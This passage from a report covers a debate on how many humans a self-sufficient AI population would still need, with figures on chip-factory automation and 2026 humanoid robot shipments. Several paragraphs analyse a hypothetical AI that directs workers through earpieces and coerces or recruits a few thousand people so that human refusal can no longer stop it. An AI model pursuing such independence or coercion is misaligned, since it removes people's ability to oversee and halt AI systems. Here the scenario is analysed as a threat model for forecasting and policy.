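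Lee was not sure about the profit, because he assumed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine work. Replacing the remaining staff would then save their salaries without making the machines run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a shortage of trained people holds back new factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them, can supply. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the hard part is passing on expertise, a problem that a robot arm does not solve.

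Cotra's first reply holds if people disappear after a long period of automation, as she expects, but not if an AI loses its human workers early. Collier also pointed out that chip making relies on thousands of other products, and there may be little money in training an AI on each of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training.

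The second reply depends on how quickly the AI can learn from its mistakes. A wafer spends about three months in a factory. If a fault appeared only in the finished chip and took 20 successive corrections to fix, the process would take about five years, close to the lifetime of the chips the AI was running on. Measuring wafers during production and testing several corrections at once would shorten this considerably.

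In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a more general version of the problem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that a system meets the failures it needs to learn from only after developers put it into real use. Developers have to wait for those failures, and people may not want to be test subjects. If no people were left, their reluctance would no longer be an obstacle, but the AI would still have to wait for failures to happen.

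There are early signs that robots can do some of this learning alone. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that lets physical robots try something, check the result and try again on their own. He calls this loop crude, and it is still far from being able to find the fault in a chip factory.

### How many people would still be needed

Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. She asked Lee to imagine an AI population that still needed a thousand people for unskilled physical work, who would wear cameras and earpieces and be told by the AI what to do. Lee agreed that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He also hoped people would refuse to take part.

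Cotra clarified that she meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee was unsure of the exact number but still disagreed, because the work is spread across many places. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. If the AI needs a mineral from Chile, and machines do 99 per cent of the work at the mine, somebody has to be there for the other 1 per cent.

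Suppose the industry that supports an AI population needs the physical work of 10 million people, and robots do 99.9 per cent of it. The rest is enough work for 10,000 people. But if that work is spread across 200,000 places too far apart to share a worker, the AI needs at least 200,000 people, each working about 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. The AI can instruct untrained workers through earpieces, but it still needs a person at each place.

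The AI could reduce the number of people it needs by flying helpers around, keeping spare machines at remote sites, closing sites it could do without, or settling for a smaller industry. Lee's estimate of tens of millions therefore looks too high for an AI trying to need as few people as possible, but getting down to Cotra's estimate of thousands would probably require it to rebuild much of industry around that aim.

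The system would depend on these people as vitamin parts, and they could stop it by refusing to work. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the drop from a million to a thousand is especially important, because an AI could coerce a few hundred or a few thousand people, or find that many willing to take its side, but nobody could easily coerce ten million.

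### What had changed by December 2026

Collier asked what the two would watch for over the next two or three years. Their answers overlapped, and some of the evidence was available by December.

| Observation | Who would watch it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More humanoid robots | Both | Yes, several times as many as a year earlier |
| Humanoids replacing a growing share of workers | Lee | Only small beginnings |
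| Better general-purpose robot control | Both | Yes |
| Better robot hands | Cotra | Open |
| Cheaper robots that are easier to repair | Lee | Open |
| More automation in chip factories and power stations | Cotra | Open |
| A count of the people AI still depends on | Cotra | Open |

Cotra had said that stagnation in robot control would push her forecast later, and the year's trials showed none. Software also moved faster than she expected. In January she predicted in Planned Obsolescence that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete half of the programming tasks that take an expert 24 hours, but a month later she wrote there that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. She had also given self-sufficient AI a 2.5 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the year, perhaps by using the roughly 10,000 humanoids then made each year. It had not arrived by early December.

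Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they were not very good, would be a sign that he was wrong. Their number did rise rapidly. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that another firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in nine months. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its full-year forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

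Estimates of China's humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year differ widely. The head of a Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), put them at more than 40,000, while IDC put them at just over 19,000. The two figures may cover different kinds of machine, but shipments grew very fast by either count.

It is less clear that the robots can keep working. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company said that building a prototype, designing for mass production and organising long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". This is very close to Lee's argument, even though AgiBot has good reason to sound optimistic.

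Most of the robots also do work that a self-sufficient AI would not need. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, and about 19 per cent to guiding visitors and serving shoppers. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, and both shares were rising. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 of some 22,000 robots, while Cotra's AI civilisation would need millions.
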